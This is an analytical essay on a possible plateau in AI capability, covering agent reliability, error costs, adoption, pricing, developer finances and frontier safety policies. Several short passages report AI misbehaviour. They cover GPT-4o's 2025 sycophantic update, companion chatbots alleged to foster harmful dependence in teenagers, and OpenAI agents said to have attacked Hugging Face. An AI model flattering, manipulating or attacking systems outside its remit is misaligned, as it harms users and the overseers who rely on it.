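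Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), where he no longer considers a constant hazard rate the most likely explanation. The change raises agents' predicted success on very long tasks and lowers it on short ones. With *k* at 0.6, the agent with a 16-hour horizon reaches a 99% success rate only on tasks of up to about 50 seconds, compared with 14 minutes under the original formula.

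Zhao shows that neither curve can settle the question. Suppose an agent's risk of failure is constant within each task, with a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. It would complete 72% of one-hour tasks and 29% of eight-hour tasks, with nearly all the eight-hour successes coming from the easier half. A single constant rate that matched the one-hour result would predict only 7% success on eight-hour tasks. Anyone who fitted one curve to these results would therefore think the risk fell with time, although it never changed within any task.

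Zhao instead compares repeated runs of the same task, and finds no model in METR's data whose runs show the risk of failure falling as a task goes on. For the five most capable models on the original suite, the runs suggest that the risk rises, as one would expect if errors compound. But this result disappears on the newer suite when Zhao uses only the tasks that people have timed, and it depends on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. The apparent rise could also mean that longer tasks are harder per minute of human work. Until someone tests agents on the same task cut to several lengths, supervisors have no good reason to watch them less closely later in a task.

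Nobody has measured a 99% horizon directly. METR says that doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Ord notes that at 99% the Weibull curve gives a horizon a twentieth as long as METR's curve does, although both fit the existing data about equally well. Hamilton estimates that telling such curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR's suite has 228. A plateau would help because models would stay in use long enough for someone to count rare failures, if companies kept and shared records.

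### Succeeding every time

Researchers measure success over repeated attempts in two ways. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each of five independent attempts has a pass@5 of almost 100% but a pass^5 of only 59%. A second agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth scores 90% on both measures. A benchmark that reports average accuracy gives the two agents the same score, but the second would be much easier to manage because its users could learn which tasks not to give it.

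The study by Rabanser and colleagues, designed mostly by computer scientists at Princeton, is the broadest attempt so far to measure reliability separately from accuracy. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. They discarded another 24 τ-bench tasks because the tasks contained errors.

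Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed the data format, and asked the agents how confident they were in their work. They combined the results into twelve metrics covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. To measure how consistent the outcomes were, they scored each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

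Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when the researchers rephrased the request. Recent models estimated their overall success rate more accurately, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at identifying which answers were wrong. They also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

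Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to attempt a task. The scoring may also contribute, because a weak model that fails a task five times scores as perfectly consistent. The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark and a language model to judge safety. The researchers' claim of an "industry-wide plateau" in reliability goes further than the τ-bench gains support, and OpenAI's internal success rates rose during 2026. But the study gives a reason to expect errors to persist, because consistency hardly changed as accuracy rose. Safety and confidence estimates did improve, perhaps because developers worked on them directly.

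### When an unreliable system pays

Whether a given failure rate is acceptable depends on what a failure costs. For a single task, the expected gain from using an agent is roughly:

gain = (success rate × time saved) − cost of checking − (errors that pass the check × cost of each)

In two invented cases, an agent does a task that would take a person an hour. In the first, it drafts summaries for use inside a company and gets 80% right. Checking each summary takes ten minutes and misses a fifth of the errors, so 4% of the summaries go out wrong, and each wrong one wastes an hour. In the second, the agent changes customer accounts and gets 95% right. Checking each change takes 20 minutes and also misses a fifth of the errors, so 1% of the changes go through wrong, but each of those takes 100 hours to fix.

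| Case (minutes per task) | Time saved | Checking | Missed errors | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, with a check | 48 | 10 | 2.4 | 35.6 |
| Summaries, no check | 48 | 0 | 12 | 36 |
| Accounts, with a check | 57 | 20 | 60 | −23 |
| Accounts, no check | 57 | 0 | 300 | −243 |
| Accounts, with a check that misses 1 error in 20 | 57 | 20 | 15 | 22 |

The agent that does the accounts loses money even though it has a better success rate than the one that writes the summaries, which makes money. Checking the summaries isn't worth the effort, so a sensible manager might stop doing it. The accounts agent is profitable only if each missed error wastes less than about 62 hours, or if somebody builds a better check. Companies can therefore profit for years from systems with high error rates, as long as they use them only for work like the summaries.

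The sum leaves out who spends the 100 hours. If customers do, the company counts a gain of 37 minutes on each checked task and may go ahead. The sum also treats the quality of checking as fixed, although people tend to check less carefully when a machine is usually right.

At scale, even a low error rate produces many failures. A million account changes with a 1% rate of missed errors would leave 10,000 customers with a faulty account. Because failures cluster by task, many of them could share one cause, and every company using the same model might run into it. Insurers and regulators therefore can't assume that these errors will average out as independent accidents do. If capability plateaus, the same faults might persist for years, but users would also have years to learn where they are. This is an inference from how failures behave now, and it assumes developers don't keep changing the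 models in ways that move the faults.

### What engineering can repair

Developers and users can make a fixed model more dependable. On Ord's constant-rate model, an agent with a 16-hour horizon has a 71% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Splitting the task into eight one-hour pieces doesn't change this by itself, because the agent has a 96% chance of completing each piece and must complete all eight. But if an automatic check after each piece catches every failure, and the agent gets one retry that is independent of the first try, the chance of completing the whole task rises to almost 99%.

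Retries help less in practice than they would if failures were independent, because failures cluster on certain tasks. Suppose an agent always completes a third of its tasks, never completes another third, and completes the rest half the time, which is close to METR's description of GPT-5. It succeeds 50% of the time on a single attempt. With a perfect check to identify successes, five attempts would succeed 97% of the time if failures were independent, but this agent would reach only 66%. Using more computing power for further attempts would barely raise that rate, since nearly all the remaining tasks are ones the agent can't do.

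Retries also cost more as tasks get longer. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive calculator based on the work of Ord and Hamilton, compares an agent's cost per successful result with the cost of human labour, which rises in proportion to task length. With a constant failure rate, a task three times as long as the agent's 50% horizon needs eight attempts on average. Most kinds of plateau would still bring cheaper models, which would make eight attempts affordable but wouldn't reduce the cost of having a person find out which attempt worked.

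Narrower tasks are often a better remedy. A company can send the agent only the kinds of request it has handled correctly hundreds of times, and give the rest to people. It can replace free-form instructions with a standard form, which should reduce the trouble with rephrased requests. It can also take away the agent's permission to delete a database or issue a large refund. That doesn't change the success rate, but it reduces the damage from each error, which was the larger problem in the account example. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they deploy an agent beyond a trial, much as aircraft need certification before they enter service.

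These methods need someone who knows what a correct result looks like, and preferably a program that can check for it. Without such a program, a person has to check the results, which may take nearly as long as doing the work. This is the case for much of the judgement-heavy work on which progress was least clear in 2026. Engineers also can't easily make a model detect its own mistakes, which it must do to request help at the right moment. And a method that works for one kind of task may not work for another. In a January note, METR (2026) reports that time horizons for operating a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research tasks.

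A narrow product could therefore become dependable enough to run alone while the underlying model stayed the same, and still below human level.

### The sceptics, and human error

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks reliability is the central weakness of current AI, and that METR's headline graph leaves it out. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, he argues that a 50% success rate does not measure dependable performance. He answers the claim that Mythos had outgrown METR's tasks by saying that there was still plenty of room for improvement at an 80% success rate, and even more at 95%. Witkin adds that when METR split the tasks in its original study by how closely they resembled messy real work, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the figure is now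 useful only as a sign of where to look for problems.

Marcus also credits much of the recent progress to tools around the models, such as code interpreters and programs that verify results. He sees this as a reason not to expect endless gains from larger models. If he is right, it is also a reason to expect reliability to keep improving for a while after the models themselves stop improving, at least in coding and mathematics, where verification works best.

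The usual reply is that people make mistakes too. METR's March note cites research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts, so requiring 99.9% reliability without any checks would rule out people as well. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that researchers should compare each model with the measured success rate of people on the same tasks, rather than with a fixed success rate. An addendum, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, gives Claude a horizon of more than 800,000 years by that standard. Its author warns against taking the number seriously and concludes only that Claude has roughly caught up with METR's human baselines, which came from people with fairly weak incentives to succeed.

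An employer choosing between an agent and a person can't assume that equal success rates make them equally safe to leave alone. Someone who slipped on an average of one trivial step in 200 and never noticed would ruin a 200-step task 63% of the time. People finish long tasks because they catch many of their slips. In METR's data, as Ord read it, people succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and on more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. If their hourly failure rate had been constant, they would have succeeded on only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which doesn't follow from its own squaring rule.) Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though he adds that mixing stronger and weaker people in one curve could produce the same pattern.

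People's mistakes also vary more from one person to the next than a model's do from one copy to the next. A second clerk will often catch what the first one missed, but a second copy of the same model is more likely to fail on the same task. An employer who replaces both clerks with an equally accurate agent would still lose some of that protection, and would need a different model, an automatic check or a person to restore it.

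## How use spreads while the models stand still

A company that can't buy a better model can often buy a cheaper one, run it on smaller machines, connect it to more of its software and reorganise its staff around it. None of these steps requires the best models to improve, though some require developers to train new models that match existing abilities at a lower cost. After several years of a plateau, AI could therefore be doing much more of the world's work while still making many of the same mistakes.

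### What a fixed level of ability costs

Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 by October 2024, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Newer estimates of how fast prices are falling range from 40% to thirteenfold a year, largely because they measure different things.

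Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared the posted prices of 500 models with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. Sellers hardly cut the prices of existing models. The decline came from new models that cost about the same as the ones they surpassed.

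That mechanism would partly fail in a plateau, because nobody could sell a better top model at the old one's price. Prices would then have to fall because developers found cheaper ways to match existing models or because competition cut their profit margins.

The thirteenfold figure comes from Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, who measured the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that they used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. For each score, they followed the cheapest model able to reach it and counted all the tokens it used. In early 2025, a score of 81% on a doctoral-level science test cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched it for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method and found a five- to tenfold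 fall each year.

Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task fell. But Zhu had token counts from only one date, in the summer of 2026, and applied them to earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, so Zhu says they can't be used to test Epoch's result. The per-token and per-task estimates apply to different customers. Emberson and Roodman's estimate applies to a customer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears. A company that built a product on one model in 2025 and kept it would probably have saved very little.

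Customers who always want the best model face rising costs instead. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose three- to eighteenfold a year, as models grew larger and reasoned at greater length. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that costs per task rose because models took on longer tasks. It puts the cost of running a model on tasks at its 50% horizon at about 3% of the human cost. If the post is right about longer tasks, this pressure on costs should fade in a plateau, when tasks stop getting longer.

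Prices would probably fall more slowly as well. Emberson and Roodman find that the cost of a given score falls by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, but by 32% a quarter two years later. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports one possible explanation: the first developer can charge extra until rivals catch up. In a plateau, models would reach no new scores, and the existing ones would all get older. Still, a fall of 32% a quarter is nearly fivefold each year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms alone, and researchers could keep finding those without making the best models any more capable.

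### Smaller models and more copies

Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one's answers (distillation), and they can store each parameter with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

If that gap stayed the same during a plateau, models running on home computers could match the frontier about a year after it stopped advancing. This is probably too optimistic, because the comparison uses benchmarks and a small model has less room to store facts. But even a somewhat weaker model would let a hospital use AI without sending patient records to another company, or let a factory use it without an internet connection. Running models locally would also make misuse harder to monitor.

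Larger models could spread too if companies kept building data centres. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in AI chips' capacity to run agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for their raw computing capacity. In another article, from October 2026, Epoch AI argues that the build-out could support more agents than the United States has workers, and asks whether there is enough work for the agents.

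### Better software around the same model

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques developers can use to improve a model after its main training run, such as tool use, better prompts, scaffolding and choosing the best of several answers. For each technique, they estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Techniques that required further training usually used less than 1% of the original run's computation.

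Those figures describe the models of 2023. Developers now train models to use tools from the start, so a new scaffold may add less. A true plateau would also rule out further gains that large.

Much useful software is less ambitious than general scaffolding. A programmer can connect a model to a company's order records, or add a check that rejects a refund larger than the original payment. Such work brings an existing ability to another workplace, and it can continue after general scaffolding stops improving.

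*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) gives more recent evidence of how much a product's form matters. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The underlying models also improved over the period, so better scaffolding can't account for the whole increase.

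### How many people use it

Programmers have adopted AI especially quickly. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI writes 29% of the functions in American Python code. When METR (2026) tried to repeat an experiment on programmers' productivity, significantly more programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI.

Firms as a whole have moved more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share using AI to produce goods or services rose from about 4% in late 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. The share was roughly twice as high when the bureau later asked about use in any business function. A firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts letters with AI or agents run its whole billing department, so exposure can keep growing after the share of firms using AI levels off.

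High use doesn't guarantee a large economic effect. Daniotti and colleagues estimate that AI raised programmers' output of code by only 3.6%. Constantin reports that the Stanford AI100 panel found no effect of AI in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns.

### More code, but little more software in use

Demirer and colleagues also examined whether the extra code led to finished products. The gain was 180% for commits, but only 50% for the number of projects a programmer worked on and 30% for releases, the packaged versions that other people can install. In four large app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no rise in total use during the first three months after launch. Their data leave out software that companies write for themselves, where AI may have helped more.

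They explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains, such as reviewing and releasing the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this work, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for it. A simplified version of their model shows how much this matters. Let *C* be the amount of code, *H* the human work and *Y* the finished software, with equal weight on code and human work:

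*Y* = (½*C*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

All three start at 1. If AI multiplies the code by 2.8 and the human work stays the same, finished software rises by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by 26%. If the company has 2.8 times the code and also doubles its capacity to review and release software, output reaches 2.3 times its starting level with the same AI model. The equal weights are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. When people are the bottleneck, companies can gain more by reorganising than by waiting for a better model.

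*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling, within a year, the number of code changes each engineer merged. By April 2026, each active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many changes as before. The paper's more cautious estimate, which removes company-wide trends, is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. The study counts code changes and doesn't measure how much useful software they produced.

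In a study by He and colleagues, developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first adopted AI, and most of the gain came later, as they used it more. If practice explains the later gain, similar gains would continue during a plateau in AI capability. But three new frontier models came out during the study, and the researchers couldn't separate the models' effects from those of practice. When they tested a made-up release date in a month without a new model, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

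Adopting AI agents raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer codebases also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. A company with decades of old code might have to rebuild much of it before agents became very useful, and a plateau in AI capability would give it time to do so.

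Reviewers couldn't keep up with the extra changes. The load on each one doubled, and the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Engineers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, but many kinds of fault don't lead to a reversal. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) reports that code warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 35% in projects that adopted coding agents, and that these problems outlasted the gains in speed. So using AI more can leave a company with software that is harder to repair, even if the AI itself is no worse.

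### Why the gains arrive late

Factories went through something similar with electricity. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes how American factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. This saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up cheaper, single-storey buildings. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899 and about half of it around 1920, and productivity surged in the 1920s.

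*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why productivity statistics can look bad in the meantime. A company that adopts a new technology spends money and staff time on training and new ways of working. National accounts largely record the cost but miss the asset it creates. Measured productivity is therefore too low while companies are investing and too high later, when they use what they built. Weak figures in 2026 are consistent with large gains later, but also with no large gains.

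Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, apply the same history to AI. They distinguish between inventing better methods, building products that use them, and spreading those products through the economy. In their view, most of AI's effects depend on the last two, which are limited by how fast people and institutions change, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A capability plateau stops only the invention of better methods, so their theory implies that AI's effects would keep growing for years, perhaps decades.

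A plateau might even speed up the spread of AI. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* asks why a customer would adopt a service now if a better and cheaper one is only weeks or months away. If models stopped improving, a lower price would be the only reason to wait, and a company could redesign a department without worrying that a new model would soon make the design obsolete. But if the plateau caused investors to panic, companies might lose the money or enthusiasm for such changes.

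### Could general agents remove the delay?

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* is a 2025 conversation between Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Arvind Narayanan. Cotra made the case against long delays. Narayanan argued that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations. This takes time, particularly when errors are expensive and few customers want to be test subjects.

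Cotra suggested that training on games, code and simulations might carry over to messier work. She thought AI systems may be unreliable mainly because they lack one or two abilities, such as noticing and correcting their own errors or learning from a few examples. If developers added those abilities, companies might not need years of data from each kind of job. Narayanan agreed that a general assistant that worked well from the start would change his mind, but he had seen no sign that more computing power alone could make agents reliable.

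Cotra's argument is a strong reason to doubt that progress will be slow, but a much weaker reason to expect fast adoption during a plateau. The abilities she describes would be new, and if a plateau began before models had them, most of the delays would remain. Models still seemed to lack them in November 2026, when Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of the six, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

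The argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that AI will probably spread faster than electric motors did. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* points out that AI can reach millions of users over existing networks, without the new equipment that earlier technologies needed. Agents can also write some of the code that connects them to a company's records, or operate old programs through the screen as a person would. But existing agents are much less dependable at using a screen than at writing code, and they can't decide who should be responsible when a refund goes to the wrong customer.

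### Five times the use, half the errors

If use can grow for years after capability stops improving, so can the number of failures. Suppose that at the start of a plateau, companies give AI 10 million tasks a month, and 2% of the results contain an error that nobody catches. Over the next four years, use grows fivefold, while better checks and narrower products halve that rate. The table uses steady rates of change and rounded figures.

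| Time | Tasks per month | Share with an uncaught error | Uncaught errors per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 million | 2.0% | 200,000 |
| After 1 year | 15 million | 1.7% | 250,000 |
| After 2 years | 22 million | 1.4% | 320,000 |
| After 3 years | 33 million | 1.2% | 400,000 |
| After 4 years | 50 million | 1.0% | 500,000 |

Someone who uses AI for the same number of tasks each month sees half as many errors as before, but an insurer or regulator looking at the whole economy sees two and a half times as many. To keep the total at 200,000, engineers would have had to cut the error rate by 80%.

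The total number of uncaught errors can't rise forever, because companies eventually run out of suitable tasks. If use stopped growing after the fourth year and the error rate kept falling at the same pace, uncaught errors would return to their original number a little over five years later. They would peak when adoption slowed, which could be years after the models stopped improving.

The table also gives every error the same weight, although companies are likely to start with easy work and try riskier tasks later. Suppose the early tasks are all like the internal summaries in the earlier example, where an uncaught error wastes one hour, but by the fourth year one task in twenty is a change to a customer's account, where an error takes 100 hours to fix. If both kinds of task have the same error rate, the time lost each month rises from 200,000 hours to almost 3 million, about 15 times as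 much.

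## What developers are paid to do when models stop improving

Cutting the rate of uncaught errors by 80% would take years of dull engineering, and developers will do it only if it pays. Until now, investors and customers have paid them mainly for better models. In a plateau, developers would have no better models to sell but would still owe money for the data centres they ordered to build those models.

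### The bill for better models

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres and the chips inside them (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Companies subtract the cost of such purchases from their profits gradually, over the years they expect to use the equipment. Spread over six years, $725 billion comes to about $120 billion a year, and over five years to $145 billion a year.

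OpenAI and Anthropic together earn less than that. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $10 billion for OpenAI and $17 billion for Anthropic. At that rate, they would bring in $108 billion a year, which wouldn't cover the yearly charge for what four companies bought in a single year, even before paying for electricity and staff.

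This comparison is rough. Some of the $725 billion pays for ordinary cloud servers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses, and buildings last much longer than six years. The four companies also have AI revenue that the $108 billion leaves out, from products such as office software and better-targeted advertising. On the other hand, developers pay data-centre owners only part of their revenue, and the owners have running costs too. If those costs took half of the owners' AI revenue, they would need $240 billion to $290 billion of it a year to cover the write-off. The annual write-off would also grow if the four companies kept spending $725 billion a year, reaching $725 billion after five or six years.

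A plateau would give developers a reason to stop buying more computing power. They could cancel their larger training runs and use the chips to serve customers instead. Anthropic might then become profitable quickly, since its operating loss for the third quarter was only $567 million. But developers have already committed to buying a great deal of computing power. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitments at around $750 billion by the end of the decade. For Anthropic, reports range from at least $518 billion, in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026), to nearly $900 billion, in *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). Unless it can leave its contracts cheaply, a developer that gives up on a larger model will have to find another use for the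 machines.

OpenAI has already had to redirect computing power on a small scale. In August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the computing power allocated to that class of model fell by 59.2% in the training workloads it analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. OpenAI concludes that computing power freed by new controls will naturally be put to other uses. In a plateau, the most obvious other use would be serving customers, so developers would want people to use AI more, whether or not customers benefited much from the extra use.

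### When rivals catch up

Once rivals match the best model, its developer can no longer charge extra for it and needs another way to recover its training costs. In the plateau story by Özcan and colleagues, the largest companies respond with productivity suites designed to lock users in. Customers whose records, habits and staff training depend on one supplier won't leave just because a rival's model is as good.

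Something like the first half of this happened in 2026, while models were still improving fast. By June, companies were using software that sends easy tasks to cheap models and only hard ones to Claude or ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*. Executives said this could cut the cost of some tasks by up to 95%. Detail, a start-up that finds software bugs, moved 90% of its work from Claude and Gemini to custom models and GLM, a Chinese model family. On Vercel's platform, DeepSeek's share of AI use rose from 1% in April to 17% in May.

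OpenAI cut its prices to win back business customers from Anthropic. The investor Dan Niles blamed the price war for part of the sector's trouble in a CNBC report reposted by Ya Libnan, *Anthropic was supposed to save the AI trade. What went wrong?* (2026). By his figures, the two companies' combined revenue grew by 75% in the second quarter and 48% in the third, while their combined losses rose from $7.9 billion to about $8.4 billion. Growth of 48% in three months is still very fast, so the price war had not stopped the two companies from expanding.

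OpenAI's results in the autumn better illustrate what a developer faces when its new model disappoints. Its sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, but GPT-6.2 had a mixed reception. At the end of November, the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast. These figures come from anonymous sources, and annualised revenue is an informal measure that extends recent sales over a whole year. OpenAI replied that its enterprise business had doubled its revenue rate in the third quarter, that advertising was "scaling rapidly", and that it was expanding its cybersecurity products (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

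But only OpenAI stumbled. Google's new Neon model was gaining users at the same time, so OpenAI's customers had a better product to switch to. If every developer stalled together, customers could switch only to something cheaper or more convenient. Sales might then hold up better than OpenAI's did, but prices might fall.

Competition over ability can also hold back commercial projects. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 won over many users, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents so that staff could make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, as Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025) reports. The pause was brief. If capability plateaued, no rival could cause such alarm by releasing a much more capable model, though one might by releasing a much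 more dependable product.

### Paid for attention

Altman had once called advertising a last resort. ChatGPT began showing adverts in February 2026, and by August they were on course to bring in $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). By early December they were on course for $3 billion a year, and OpenAI planned to show adverts more widely.

Advertising is attractive because most ChatGPT users pay nothing. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying users, or 8.5% of those who use it each week, according to Znews' *Công ty mẹ ChatGPT lỗ gần 11 tỷ USD* (2026), which leaves more than a billion who don't pay. Spread over all of them, $3 billion a year is less than $3 each, whereas a standard $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year. If better models no longer persuade these users to subscribe, showing them more adverts is one of the few ways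 left to earn anything from them.

A company that sells advertising earns more when people spend longer with its product. When OpenAI announced its adverts in January 2026, it promised that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers and said that it does not optimise for time spent. OpenAI's own figures, reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort*, show that people send about 50% more messages a day six months after opening an account than in their first month. They also try twice as many kinds of task, which suggests that much of the increase is useful. But advertisers would value the same growth even if it were mostly habit.

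OpenAI has already made a model worse by training it to please people. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in a trial had liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

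None of this required a more capable model. A developer can tune the same model to seek users' approval more or less, and if capability plateaued, tuning would be one of the main ways left to make a product feel new. Public ridicule got the update withdrawn within days, but a subtler change that raised use by a few per cent might have stayed in place.

Companion products, which are chatbots that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character, depend even more directly on users' attachment. Özcan and colleagues expect them to become both more emotionally intuitive and more addictive during a plateau. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and the companion company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide, alleging that the companion product had drawn him into a harmful dependence. Character.AI said it took users' safety seriously. It added protections for teenagers and, in November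 2025, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

General chatbots have led to similar claims. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They allege, among other things, that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o before a rival Google product. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that Raine misused ChatGPT in violation of its terms and that it repeatedly told him to seek help.

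These cases show that a developer may earn revenue from an engaging product long before it bears the costs. They don't show how common such harm is, and a settlement doesn't establish what caused a death. Character.AI restricted teenagers' conversations about a year after Garcia sued. During a plateau, companies would have time to make more corrections like this, but also to become dependent on the income.

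### Who would pay for safety work?

Safety research is easy to cut when a company needs to save money, because cutting it rarely affects the next quarter's sales. The developers under the most pressure in 2026 had not obviously cut it. At OpenAI, documented working weeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Some of the increase came from new hires and the rest from researchers who moved from other work. Growth sped up markedly after July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

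That is encouraging, but a 77% rise from a small base could still leave safety with a small share of the company's research. A serious incident also seems to have prompted much of the growth, so a few years without one might reverse it.

OpenAI has also repeatedly broken up the teams responsible for this work. Gizmodo describes a series of them, from the Superalignment team, which dissolved in May 2024 after its leader left, to Mission Alignment, which OpenAI disbanded in February 2026. According to The Next Web, the company has since merged safety work into its research organisation, and its head of safety, Heidecke, has left. OpenAI presents the merger as a way to build safety into research. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model may well fix more of its faults, but they may also find it harder to argue for delaying its launch.

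Frontier safety policies could stop working in a plateau even if nobody weakened them. Most tie new safeguards to dangerous capabilities and require tests when a model becomes more powerful. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, for example, called for a full assessment when a model had four times the effective training computation of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of other improvements had accumulated. In a plateau, a developer might never reach the first trigger, and it could dispute whether it had reached the second, since small improvements are hard to add up. Yet the same model could gain millions of new users, access to bank accounts and permission to act alone, none of which counts as a new capability.

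Anthropic's replacement policy, in force since 24 February 2026, would handle this better in one respect, because it commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months, even during a plateau. But Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. As Semafor explained in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Leaders lose their lead in most kinds of plateau, so a condition that Anthropic wrote for a fast race could rule out a pause just when the race had slowed and a pause would be least damaging.

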